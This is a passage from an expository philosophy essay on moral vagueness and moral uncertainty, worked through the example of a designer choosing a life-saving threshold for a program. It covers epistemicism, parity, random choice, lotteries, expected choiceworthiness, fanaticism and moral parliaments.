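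*Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) instead defends shifty views, and objects that the story about the anthropologist assumes linguistic data can resolve moral indeterminacies. If 13 strangers really is a borderline case, a complete survey would only confirm that usage leaves it open. This is a good reply for cases that are unsettled, but the couple didn't know whether theirs was one, and they learned from the survey that it wasn't. Wen also defends a shifty view, but one for a minimal form of moral realism. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the epistemic view against several recent objections, so realists have not agreed that ontic vagueness is their only option.

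Expressivists avoid the dispute about moral facts because they think that moral judgements express attitudes or plans instead of describing the world. They still have to explain what attitude a person has towards a borderline case. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, argues that they can't. Indifference is the wrong attitude, because people can care a great deal about a borderline case. Rejecting both verdicts is also the wrong attitude, because the case is hard when both seem compelling. If the expressivist says that you feel only weak disapproval of letting the 13 strangers die, that could mean either that you are unsure it is wrong or that you are sure it is a minor wrong.

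Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, agrees that there is a problem but offers a solution based on the idea that borderline questions resist inquiry. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, gives an expressivist theory of vague words in general, which treats vagueness as indecision about where to draw lines. Applied to your friend, this would mean that you have not made up your mind about L, and you need not have missed any hidden fact. The theory fits Dougherty's observation that information about language leaves the practical question open, but it is harder to reconcile with the feeling that you could decide and still get it wrong.

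### The borderline zone has blurred edges

The illustration has a flaw that affects most of these views. It makes six strangers a clear case and seven a borderline one, but an exact start to the borderline zone is no easier to believe than an exact limit at 11. If you clearly may save your friend rather than six strangers, adding one more stranger can hardly make that unclear. But repeating that step implies that you clearly may let a thousand strangers die to save your friend. A word has higher-order vagueness if there are borderline cases of its borderline cases.

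Supervaluationists can say that it is also vague which limits are acceptable. Perhaps they run from 6 to 20, but 5 to 22 and 7 to 19 would describe the range equally well. Saving your friend rather than five strangers is clearly permissible under all three descriptions. With six or seven strangers, whether the case is clear depends on the description. But this only moves the exact edge to between five and six, and blurring it again requires another set of descriptions. Dougherty notes that this problem is one motive for epistemicism, because semantic theories may be unable to avoid exact boundaries in the end.

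A degree view has the same trouble at the point where the degree of truth first drops below 1. It also makes the borderline cases more precise than they seem, since nothing about 13 strangers suggests a degree of exactly 8/15. Defenders of ontic vagueness have to say either that an exact line separates settled from unsettled moral facts or that it is unsettled where the settled facts end. Epistemicists have the simplest answer, which is that the edges of the zone are also exact and unknowable.

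A programmer who adds a third output for borderline cases has to place two exact lines instead of one. Five categories would require four lines, though they may still be useful if less depends on each line.

### One more life may not settle the choice

The choice between your friend and 13 strangers may be hard for a reason other than vagueness. Suppose you ask which option is better, taking friendship into account, rather than which is permissible. Neither seems better, but the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally good either. Saving 14 strangers is better than saving 13 of them, so if saving your friend were exactly as good as saving the 13, it would be worse than saving the 14. Yet adding one stranger doesn't seem to make saving the strangers better than saving your friend.

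Real ties are different because a small improvement to one option breaks them. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* describes someone who is about to give money to a charity and can pay with either of two credit cards. They have no reason to prefer either card until one company offers to add 0.5% to the donation, which settles the choice at once.

The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that two options can be on a par, meaning neither is better, but they are not equal. Dougherty illustrates this with Michelangelo and Mozart, since neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal. Such options are often called incommensurable, because there seems to be no common scale for measuring them. If your friend and the 13 strangers are on a par, it is a settled fact that neither option is better, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody knows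 which is better.

John Broome thinks that vagueness can explain these cases without a new relation. Williams defends his idea with a simple model in which each option has a score for each of two values and A is the weight of the first value. Suppose that saving your friend scores 10 for friendship and 1 for lives saved, while saving N strangers scores 0 for friendship and N for lives. The totals are

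friend: 10A + (1 − A)

strangers: (1 − A)N.

Now suppose that A lies somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3, but no value in that range is the correct one. Across that range, your friend's total rises from 4, the same as for six strangers, to 7, the same as for 21. Your friend comes out ahead of 13 strangers if A is more than about 0.55, and ahead of 14 if A is more than about 0.57. Adding the fourteenth stranger changes the result only if A is between those two figures, so the choice remains unsettled. Broome's account therefore reproduces the small-improvement argument without parity.

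Chang objects that choosing a weight leaves something unresolved. If you save your friend and someone else in the same position saves the strangers, you seem to disagree about something real, whereas two people who resolve a merely vague matter differently have only made different arbitrary decisions. Williams replies with a case in which no values conflict. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that there will be no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now if Omega does hard manual labour later. This is a good bargain if they are the same person, but if they aren't, Alpha is forcing a stranger to do hard labour for her holiday. Williams thinks Alpha has the same reason for anguish as someone torn between two values, and that a slightly better holiday wouldn't settle her choice.

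This weakens Chang's objection, because it suggests that lasting doubt about a choice is not a sign of parity in particular. Parity may still occur, but it can't replace vagueness. As Dougherty points out, it is vague when it becomes wrong to destroy a developing embryo, and no two values are obviously in conflict there. Parity is also vague itself. As the number of strangers grows, saving them eventually becomes better than saving your friend, and no particular stranger seems to end the parity.

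Either account creates a risk for a program that compares options two at a time. The program could switch from saving 14 strangers to saving your friend, then from saving your friend to saving 13 of those strangers. Neither switch looks like a mistake, but after both, one fewer stranger is saved and nothing is gained. Williams reports that Chang thinks earlier choices must therefore limit later ones.

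### What more data could reveal

A designer who has to give a program a value for L could survey people, but the survey would measure L only if L exists and people's opinions are evidence of its value. Suppose a survey asks whether you may save your friend rather than 13 strangers, and half say yes. With 100 answers, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. A large enough survey can therefore measure opinion very precisely, even if there is no L to find.

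In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) connect theories of vagueness with the kinds of feedback people use to make AI systems safe. They argue that different groups have adopted standards from these theories without examining them. They pair epistemicism with preference learning, ontic vagueness with refusal, and semantic vagueness with equitable outcomes.

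Preference learning means working out what people value from what they do and choose. Dobbe and colleagues link it to epistemicism because, if every boundary is exact, more information may help to reveal it. That doesn't follow from Williamson's view, on which a belief about the value of L would still be unsafe after a million more observations. Schoenfield thinks Williamson's view implies that someone could in principle work out the limit from enough facts about how people use the word. But this would also require knowing exactly how usage determines meaning, and no record of people's choices supplies that. If L instead depends on a real moral category, as some realists believe, people's choices are evidence of L only if people are good at detecting that category.

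Dobbe and colleagues also say that epistemicists must hold that, of any two comparable options, either one is better or they are equal. But an epistemicist could accept parity and hold that it begins and ends at exact, unknown numbers of strangers. Preference learning doesn't need epistemicism either, because a designer who thinks L has no exact value may still want to know what people prefer, so that the system's choices don't surprise them.

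Dobbe and colleagues use "ontic vagueness" more broadly than Schoenfield does. Their version, ontic incomparabilism, holds that no set of definitions could fully capture the world, and they link it to the view that human values are too varied for any single scheme. They pair it with a form of feedback called refusal, which means rejecting a system's specification as unsuitable, as some critics of facial recognition have done. Unsettled moral facts don't by themselves support refusal. If it is unsettled whether you may save your friend rather than 13 strangers, it can still be settled for three strangers and for a hundred, and a system could be useful in those cases. Someone may have good reasons to reject a system altogether, such as its effects on people who already have little power, but those reasons don't depend on a theory of vagueness. Dobbe and colleagues call it an open question whether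 refusal alone can lead to a more just society.

On their account of semantic vagueness, a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. They associate this with fuzziness, which allows partial membership of a category, and with efforts to measure and reduce bias between social groups. This last connection is the loosest of the three. Limits of 10 and 15 are both acceptable ways to make "permissible" exact, and a program could apply either equally to everyone. Using 10 for some people's friends and 15 for others' would be unfair, but it would be just as unfair if L had an exact value. "Fair" is also a vague word, so it can't make the others exact.

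The pairings may still accurately describe what researchers and activists tend to favour. Dobbe and colleagues argue that each kind of feedback is incomplete and that, rather than choosing one pairing, developers and the people affected by a system should deliberate together about what it is meant to do. To support this, they extend Chang's idea of parity from one person's choice to choices among groups with different interests and amounts of power.

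That extension can hide the difference between a disagreement and a borderline case. If one group wants a limit of 7 and another wants 20, they disagree about 13 strangers even if neither group finds the case hard. More information might change someone's mind, and bargaining might produce a compromise at 12. If everyone agrees that 13 is a borderline case, they have no dispute to settle, but the program still needs a number. Surveys and discussion can show roughly where the clear cases end. The designer has to choose a value for L even if L has no exact value. If Williamson is right that it has one, the designer cannot find out whether the choice was correct.

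## What should be done in a borderline case?

Suppose you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary as party president, and you have since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares two versions of this case. In one, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were so drunk that it's doubtful whether you could promise anything. Another guest might be able to help in the first version, but in the second there is nothing left to find out, and you still have to vote.

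It can be unsettled in the same way whether you may save your friend instead of 13 strangers. This case may be easy to resolve, because saving the strangers is presumably not wrong. Williams thinks that a good person who can choose between a clearly permissible act and a borderline one will choose the clearly permissible one. If you have promised a bower bird something blue and can bring it a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon. By the same reasoning, you should save the strangers. The reasoning also applies to borderline cases of killing one person to save many. If such killing is never required, an agent can always refuse without doing wrong.

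The hard cases are those in which each option might be required. Suppose you have promised to protect your friend. You must save your friend if there are L or fewer strangers, and the strangers if there are more. As before, any whole number from 6 to 20 is an acceptable value of L. With 13 strangers, you must save your friend on eight of these 15 values and the strangers on the other seven.

### Making up your mind

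Williams proposes that you may do anything that is not clearly wrong, so you may save either your friend or the strangers. He argues that anyone who blames you for saving your friend must claim that L is below 13, which is unsettled. A critic who stays neutral about L cannot condemn either choice. Williams admits that you may still feel uneasy, because you could easily have made the other choice, which you would now consider wrong. He compares such a decision to a good cup of coffee from an unreliable machine.

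Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, argues that when you decide a borderline case, you also make up your mind about similar cases in the future. His procedure starts with all the acceptable cutoffs. When a case comes up, you choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of the remaining cutoffs that require it. You then rule out every cutoff that would make your choice wrong.

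With 13 strangers, you have an 8/15 chance of saving your friend. If you do, the limits from 6 to 12 are ruled out and those from 13 to 20 remain. If the next case involves 16 strangers, five of these remaining limits require you to save your friend, so the chance is now 5/8, whereas it would have been 5/15 at the start. After enough varied cases, only one limit is left, and you have a sharp cutoff that you never chose directly.

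The order of the cases matters too. If the number of strangers rises one at a time and you have already saved your friend rather than 12, the chance that you will save your friend rather than 13 is 8/9. Williams thinks this captures the pressure people feel, when classifying colour patches that run gradually from red to orange, to call a patch red if they have just called the previous one red. He concedes that people who switch to "not red" often go back and reclassify the last few patches, which his procedure doesn't allow.

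He claims to have shown only that choosing at random could be rational, not that people ought to do it. His case for letting earlier choices bind later ones is stronger. In his example, Alpha buys an investment that will pay out to Omega, then sells it back for half the price. Each deal is acceptable by itself, but together they are a sure loss.

The same thing can happen with lives. Suppose that on Monday you save a friend rather than 14 strangers, and on Tuesday you save 13 strangers rather than another friend to whom you made the same promise. No single limit L permits both choices, because the first requires L to be at least 14 and the second requires it to be below 13. If you had made the opposite choice each day, you would have saved one friend and 14 strangers, instead of one friend and 13 strangers.

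### Can you change your mind?

In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) defends a view that rules out basic constraints of this kind. On a time-slice theory, what it is rational for you to do now depends on your present state of mind, not on what you decided earlier. Moss argues that we should think about people torn between interpretations of a situation the way we think about people torn between incommensurable values. For example, someone who chose medicine over music at 20 may choose music at 30 without having been irrational either time.

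This objection is serious in the case of the rescues. By Tuesday, Monday's 14 strangers are already dead, and it is hard to see why having let them die should count against saving 13 others. If you no longer find Monday's choice convincing, consistency looks like a poor reason to let the 13 die.

The objection has less force against a designer. When she writes a program's rule, both Monday and Tuesday are still in the future, and she can see that some pairs of choices will save one fewer person with no compensating benefit. Her present aims give her a reason to avoid those pairs, so she need not believe that past choices bind anyone. She could still let the program's limit change later if people reconsidered it.

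### Expected moral value

In *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, Dunaway (2017) outlines a different answer, which is to maximise expected moral value. An act's expected moral value is the average of its value across the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The two approaches differ on compromises. Williams describes a patient who is borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Suppose the excellent treatment would do a living patient 100 units of good and the mediocre one 60, while neither would do a dead patient any good. The resources they use would otherwise have done other patients 40 and 10 units of good, respectively.

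| Treatment | Net value if the patient is alive | Net value if the patient is dead | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Cheap | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors simply don't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment is the best bet, and Williams agrees. But if the patient's state is unsettled, he thinks the cheap treatment is forbidden. Every acceptable line between life and death counts the patient as either alive or dead, and the cheap treatment isn't the best option in either case. The doctors must then choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and none. The right choice therefore depends on whether the patient's state is unsettled or merely unknown, and the doctors may have no way of telling.

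Maximising expected value allows the compromise if we can assign a probability to a borderline case, but whether we can depends on what vagueness is. Dunaway accepts this and concludes that we can't work out how to reason about ethical vagueness without assuming a particular theory of vagueness.

Williams's bower bird shows how the theory can change the advice. The bird wants as many blue objects as possible and can get either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. Suppose a rescuer can likewise save either one being who is clearly a person or two who are borderline persons, and value is the number of beings saved of whom it is true that they are persons.

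| What is true of the two borderline beings | Value of saving them | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hidden fact, and the rescuer is 60% sure that both are persons | 1.2 | The two |
| It is true to degree 0.6 that each is a person | 1.2 | The two |
| It is neither true nor false that they are persons | 0 | The one |
| It is both true and false that they are persons | 2 | The two |

If the probability were 40%, or the degree 0.4, the value in the top two rows would fall to 0.8 and the rescuer should save the one. Williams's own view does not fit in the table, because saving the two is worth 2 on some acceptable boundaries and 0 on others, with no single value overall. Telling a machine to maximise expected moral value is therefore not enough to determine its choice, and more data about the two beings would not change that.

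Ordinary expected value also implies that even the smallest improvement to one of two tied options makes it the better choice. This fits badly with cases where adding one stranger to a side doesn't settle which side to save. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the dominant views about how to act when uncertain about values can't be applied to people who give some credence to an indeterminate moral theory. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. A person could then be free to save either side, even after a small improvement to one.

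### Tossing a coin

Williams recommends choosing at random but objects to tossing a coin. Suppose that, on each acceptable limit, doing what the limit requires is worth 100 and doing the opposite is worth 0. A toss is then worth 50 on every acceptable limit, so none of them recommends it, even if a random choice would have produced the same outcomes with the same odds. Williams finds this puzzling but accepts it, partly because making a choice, unlike tossing a coin, means taking a position that guides later choices.

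His argument assumes that giving both sides a chance has little value of its own. If the fairness of the toss were worth more than 50, the toss would be the best option whatever the limit.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 for giving both sides a chance even in cases that most people find clear. In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, because that gives each of the six an equal chance of living. He thought that five deaths are not five times as great a loss as one, because nobody suffers all five.

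Other philosophers have considered a lottery with chances in proportion to the numbers. The rescuer could draw one of the six names and save that person, along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. The one then has a 1/6 chance and the five have a 5/6 chance, so the average number saved is

(1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 5) ≈ 4.33.

| Policy | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
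|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

On average, the proportional lottery saves two thirds of a life fewer than always saving the five. It gives the one a 1/6 chance of living and lowers the chance of each of the five by the same amount. The rescuer can tell the one that his name went into the draw on the same terms as everyone else's, whereas a rule of saving the larger group excludes him from the start.

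Whether that is worth two thirds of a life depends partly on when people judge the policy. If the six had to choose one before learning who would need the whole supply, each would have an 83% chance of surviving if the rescuer saved the five, 72% under the proportional lottery and 50% under the coin toss. They would all have reason to choose saving the five, since the lottery is better only for someone who already knows he is the one who needs the whole supply.

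With one person against n, a proportional lottery saves (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer people on average than always saving the larger group, so the average loss stays below one life however large n is. A coin toss saves (n − 1)/2 fewer, or 499.5 when n is 1,000. But the proportional lottery's small average loss comes from a small chance of disaster. When n is 1,000, there is a 1 in 1,001 chance that the rescuer will let 1,000 people die.

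None of these odds depends on L. A proportional lottery gives your friend a 1/14 chance against 13 strangers, whether or not you promised to protect him. Under Williams's procedure he has an 8/15 chance in your first case, because his odds depend on how many of the acceptable limits require you to keep the promise. Someone who uses a proportional lottery for a borderline case has therefore decided that the promise should not improve your friend's odds.

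### Lines set by law

Legislators often deal with a vague boundary by stipulating an exact one. In many countries, for example, a person legally becomes an adult at 18. An exact age is justified because courts, banks and young people need to know who can sign a contract. An age of 17 or 19 might have served nearly as well, but a similar objection could be made to any age. The choice also does limited harm, because a 17-year-old has to wait at most a year and nearly everyone is on each side of the line at some point.

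Much of this defence also applies to L. If all 15 limits really are equally acceptable, a designer who picks 13 makes no mistake that picking 12 would have avoided. Setting the number before anyone is in danger also prevents rescuers from adjusting it to favour people they like.

The defence fails when the line is outside the acceptable range. A limit of 500 would be just as exact and as easy to publish, but it would require you to let hundreds of people die in cases where that is clearly wrong. The defence also fails when the line creates an unnecessary jump in weight, as the hospital's 50% cutoff did.

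Even when a line is acceptable, people on the wrong side of it die and never get to cross it, unlike people below the age of majority. The need for some line explains why L should have a number, but it doesn't show that the number should be applied without a lottery or a right of appeal.

There can also be reasons to wait before fixing a number. Constantinescu suggests that moral vagueness can reflect healthy indecision, in which people leave room for further debate and tolerate different opinions. A published limit of 13 could end that debate early, especially once people have built other rules around it. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving the limit an expiry date, after which someone has to argue for it again.

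### Asking a person

A program can also leave borderline cases to a person. This is useful when a case is borderline only because the program lacks information. For example, a doctor at the bedside may notice something that isn't in the patient's record.

If all the facts are known, the person has to choose among the same 15 limits as the program, with no better evidence about which to use. She can still listen to the people affected, take responsibility for the decision and explain it afterwards, which may be reason enough to ask her. But there is no correct value of L, and another person on the next shift may choose differently.

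Asking a person also takes time. Suppose that each stranger's chance of survival falls by one percentage point a minute and that a consultation takes ten minutes. If the answer is to save the 13 strangers, the delay reduces the expected number of survivors by 1.3. That loss may be worth accepting if the person can supply a missing fact, but it is harder to justify if the person can only make the same arbitrary choice that the program could have made at once.

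Williams's rule seems to forbid delaying a choice even when the delay does no harm. The philosopher Adam Elga asked Williams to consider someone who can put off a choice for a few minutes in return for a small bonus. Let the bonus be worth 1, and the right and wrong choices 100 and 0 as before. Waiting seems obviously better, because it keeps both options open. But if you expect to choose at random later, with equal odds, waiting is worth only 51 on every limit, while on each limit one of the immediate choices is worth 100.

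Williams is most attracted to the reply that you should assume you will act rationally later. Each limit then treats the choice it recommends as certain, which makes waiting worth 101. This reply depends on you making the later choice yourself. If you hand the decision to a colleague whose answer nobody can predict, she resembles the coin, and Williams's reasoning seems to count against asking her. He does not discuss this case. You could avoid this result by giving some value to her taking responsibility, just as a defender of lotteries gives some value to fairness.

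### A thousand identical cases

Suppose a program has promised to protect one person in each of 1,000 emergencies. Each time, it can save either that person or 13 strangers, and the same 15 limits are acceptable. The table compares four policies. The referral figures are based on the assumption that a different person decides each case and that these people's opinions divide in the same proportions as the limits.

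| Policy | Who survives | Consistency | Predictability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random once, then stick to it | All 1,000 protected people or all 13,000 strangers | Every case ends the same way | None before the first case, complete afterwards | The losing side has no chance after the first case |
| Proportional lottery | On average, 71 protected people and about 12,070 strangers | Identical cases end differently | Only the totals | Each name has an equal chance in the draw |
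| Fixed limit of 13 | All 1,000 protected people | Every case ends the same way | Complete from the start | The same rule for all, but the strangers have no chance |
| Refer each case to a person | On average, 533 protected people and about 6,070 strangers | Identical cases end differently | Poor, unless people's views are known | Survival depends on who is on duty |

Maximising expected value would behave like the fixed limit, since the same inputs always give the same answer. If a program repeated the choice a thousand times, changing that limit from 13 to 12 would save all 13,000 strangers instead of the 1,000 protected people. In a single emergency, it may be easy to accept that nothing favours 13 over 12, but over a thousand repetitions that arbitrary difference determines which of 14,000 people are saved.

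Williams imagines putting duplicates of Alpha through the same choice to see how she is disposed to act. On his account, some would accept the broker's offer and others would refuse, and none would be irrational. Programs actually have duplicates, but Williams, Moss and Dunaway don't discuss one rule copied across many machines, so we can only infer how their views apply to that case.

If each copy draws its own limit, the copies can repeat the mistake from Monday and Tuesday at the same time in different places. Suppose one copy must choose between its protected person and 14 strangers, and another between its protected person and 13 strangers. The first has a 7/15 chance of saving its protected person, and the second has a 7/15 chance of saving the strangers. Both happen in about 22% of such pairs, and each time the opposite choices would have saved one more stranger and the same number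 of protected people. Moss's objection doesn't apply here, because neither decision is in the past.

The designer can prevent it by drawing one limit at random before installing the program and giving that limit to every copy. Before the draw, a protected person facing 13 strangers has an 8/15 chance that the result will favor them. After it, all 1,000 cases end the same way, so the person in the 500th emergency may have lost a draw held years earlier. A shared limit also repeats any mistake across cases. If later debate showed that only limits from 6 to 10 had ever been acceptable, a program with a limit of 13 would have chosen wrongly in all 1,000 emergencies, whereas rescuers who each chose their own limit would have done so in only some of them.

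## Can uncertainty about morality replace the cutoff?

A designer who cannot defend any single threshold for killing could give a program several and have it weight each by her confidence in it. This would treat her problem as one of moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the nets would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether it would be wrong to buy the meal.

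Their default rule combines two quantities. Alice's credence in a moral theory is her degree of confidence in it, between 0 and 1. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a given theory favours it. If C₁ is her credence in one theory and W₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A under that theory, and so on for the other theories, then

expected choiceworthiness of A = C₁ × W₁(A) + C₂ × W₂(A) + …

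and Alice should choose the option with the highest total.

The rule copies a standard way of dealing with uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

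### Three thresholds, one switch

Suppose the program can save N people by killing one. If the threshold is T, killing scores N − T and refusing scores 0. This is the version of threshold deontology in which the constraint works like a heavy weight. The designer has a credence of 0.3 in T = 10, 0.4 in T = 100 and 0.3 in T = 1,000. The expected choiceworthiness of killing is then

0.3(N − 10) + 0.4(N − 100) + 0.3(N − 1,000) = N − 343.

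So the program refuses to kill one person to save 342 but may do so to save 343. This cutoff is only a choice flip. The weight of lives doesn't jump at 343, because each extra person adds one to the score there, as everywhere else. The designer has no credence in a threshold of 343, just as Jill doesn't believe that A is the best drug.

The result is less smooth if the constraint works like a switch. Suppose killing scores −1 below each theory's threshold and +1 at or above it. Its expected score is then −1 for fewer than 10 lives, −0.4 from 10, 0.4 from 100 and 1 from 1,000. The score rises in three jumps of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 instead of one jump of 2. If the designer spread her credence evenly over a thousand possible thresholds, each jump would be only 0.002. Moral uncertainty can therefore turn many sharp rules into an almost graded one, but only for someone whose credence is spread across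 many thresholds.

Other ways of combining the theories put the cutoff elsewhere. The designer could follow the theory she finds most credible, which gives a cutoff of 100. She could also choose whichever option is more likely to be right, which amounts to a vote weighted by credence. Killing gets 0.3 of the vote starting at 10 lives and 0.7 starting at 100, so this rule also switches to killing at 100.

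Both rules ignore how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with a credence of 49% that the members of some animal species matter morally. An act would benefit a human very slightly and harm the animals massively. The most credible theory favours the act, yet going ahead seems reckless.

Following the most credible theory also makes the answer depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the designer's credence of 0.4 in a threshold of 100 is split into 0.2 in T = 99 and 0.2 in T = 101. Her most credible thresholds are now 10 and 1,000, tied at 0.3 each. The split barely changes the majority rule, which now switches at 101, and expected choiceworthiness still switches at 343. But with three or more options, the majority rule can favour one option over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first.

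A different weakness of expected choiceworthiness is that it is sensitive to the exact credences. MacAskill and colleagues use exact numbers for convenience and don't assume that people have precise credences. But a program needs precise credences, so the designer has to specify those instead of an exact threshold. Each percentage point of credence that she moves from T = 100 to T = 1,000 raises the cutoff by nine lives. If she can say only that her credence in T = 1,000 is between 0.25 and 0.35, the cutoff could be anywhere from 298 to 388.

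Some philosophers think that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what anyone ought to do. Brian Weatherson argues that people who act on their credences in moral theories care about rightness as such, instead of the things that matter, such as the people in danger. Elizabeth Harman argues that if our duties depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't. These are objections to a view about duty, and they give little help to a designer who can't program a system to use the true threshold because she doesn't know what it is.

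### What one per cent of credence can do

Now suppose the designer reads a book that makes her take a much stricter view slightly seriously. She moves 0.01 of her credence from T = 1,000 to T = 1,000,000. The cutoff becomes

0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.29 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,333.

She is still 99% confident that the threshold is no higher than 1,000, but the program would now let 10,332 people die. This problem is called fanaticism: a theory with low credence dominates a decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. It is worst with absolutism, because if killing is infinitely bad under a theory, any credence in that theory above zero rules out killing one person, however many people that would save.

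In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a small firefighting robot in a burning building that has time to reach only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room and will die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is a 50% chance that they are not at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that favours the left-hand room, where it would save two people on average. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory with an absolute duty to help the person in immediate danger.

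| Room | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right-hand room, as it would if its credence in utilitarianism were zero. Szabo and colleagues prove more generally that, under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with high enough stakes can settle the ranking of the options, however small the credence in it.

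One could accept this and say that the robot is being careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for letting small chances of huge effects count heavily. Suppose we can either benefit one of 1,000 people, chosen at random, or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the second option offers a larger benefit, so everyone has reason to prefer it. The same holds for a billion people and a one in a billion chance. But this argument concerns uncertainty about facts, and everyone agrees on what the benefit is. The million lives in the designer's example are different because that figure comes from one moral theory, and she has to decide how to compare its scores with those of the other theories.

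### Whose unit?

The calculations so far assume that all the theories share a scale. One life saved is worth one point under each of them, and they disagree only about how bad killing is. Andrew Sepielli and Christian Tarsney have both suggested using points of agreement like this as common ground for comparing theories. But the designer could just as well let the theories agree that killing costs one point and disagree about how much each life saved is worth. Killing then scores

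N/T − 1,

which is still zero when N = T, so every theory gives the same verdict as before in every case. The expected choiceworthiness is

0.3(N/10 − 1) + 0.4(N/100 − 1) + 0.3(N/1,000 − 1) = 0.0343N − 1,

and the program may kill to save 30 people instead of 343. Nothing about the credences or the thresholds has changed.

On this scale, moving 0.01 of credence to T = 1,000,000 leaves the cutoff at 30. But fanaticism now comes from theories with low thresholds. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.99 in T = 1,000,000 and 0.01 in a theory on which killing is no worse than letting someone die, so that T = 1. The program would kill one person to save 100, even though the designer is almost certain that this is gravely wrong.

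The effect of giving some credence to absolutism depends heavily on the scale used for its values. In the finite version described earlier, killing has a value of −1,000, and the value of saving lives rises towards 900 without reaching it. Another version makes killing infinitely bad. Both forbid killing for any number of lives when death is certain. If the designer moves 0.01 of her credence from T = 1,000 to the finite version, on the original scale, the cutoff stays between 338 and 347. If she moves it to the infinite version instead, there is no cutoff.

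Some philosophers think all moral theories use a single scale of choiceworthiness, so each theory already comes with its units. Others, including Brian Hedden, think comparing choiceworthiness across theories is impossible. Many theories don't supply numbers at all. Kant's ethics classifies acts as permitted or forbidden, and doesn't imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. The theories in the example with N and T are unusually easy to compare because they differ in only one number, but even they have two reasonable scales that disagree by a factor of more than ten.

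### Normalising, voting and trimming

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose making theories comparable by rescaling their scores so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, across the possible options. This prevents a theory from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers.

The result depends on which options go into the calculation. If the designer normalises each choice separately, there are only two scores, N − T and 0, and rescaling makes the gap between them the same for every theory. The program then follows whichever side has more total credence, so it switches at 100. She could instead divide each theory's scores by the square root of their average variance over many such choices. If N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, the cutoff is 327, and moving 0.01 of credence to T = 1,000,000 only lowers it to 326.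 If N can be anything up to 10,000, the original credences give a cutoff of 374. Variance normalisation deals well with fanaticism here, but the designer needs a reason for choosing one range of emergencies over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that there is a principled way to make this choice for all possible options.

Voting works even for theories that only rank options. In a Borda count, for example, an option earns points according to how many others it beats under each theory. With only two options, this gives the same result as the majority rule.

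The moral parliament is a more elaborate kind of voting that Nick Bostrom described in 2009 and Newberry and Ord developed in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates can bargain before they vote. With 100 seats, the thresholds of 10, 100 and 1,000 get 30, 40 and 30 delegates. If 150 lives are at stake, the delegates for T = 100 slightly favour killing, while those for T = 1,000 strongly oppose it. The delegates for T = 1,000 could offer their support on another question in return for votes against killing. A delegate for T = 1,000,000 would have one seat and could not control the vote. But the outcome depends on what else is on the agenda, so the program might kill to save 150 people one day and refuse on another.

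The outcome in a moral parliament also depends on the voting rule. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports an earlier study in which the language model GPT-4.1 played representatives of groups with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both left everyone better off. The representatives bargained for groups rather than moral theories, but a moral parliament faces the same choice between overriding a minority and rarely reaching agreement.

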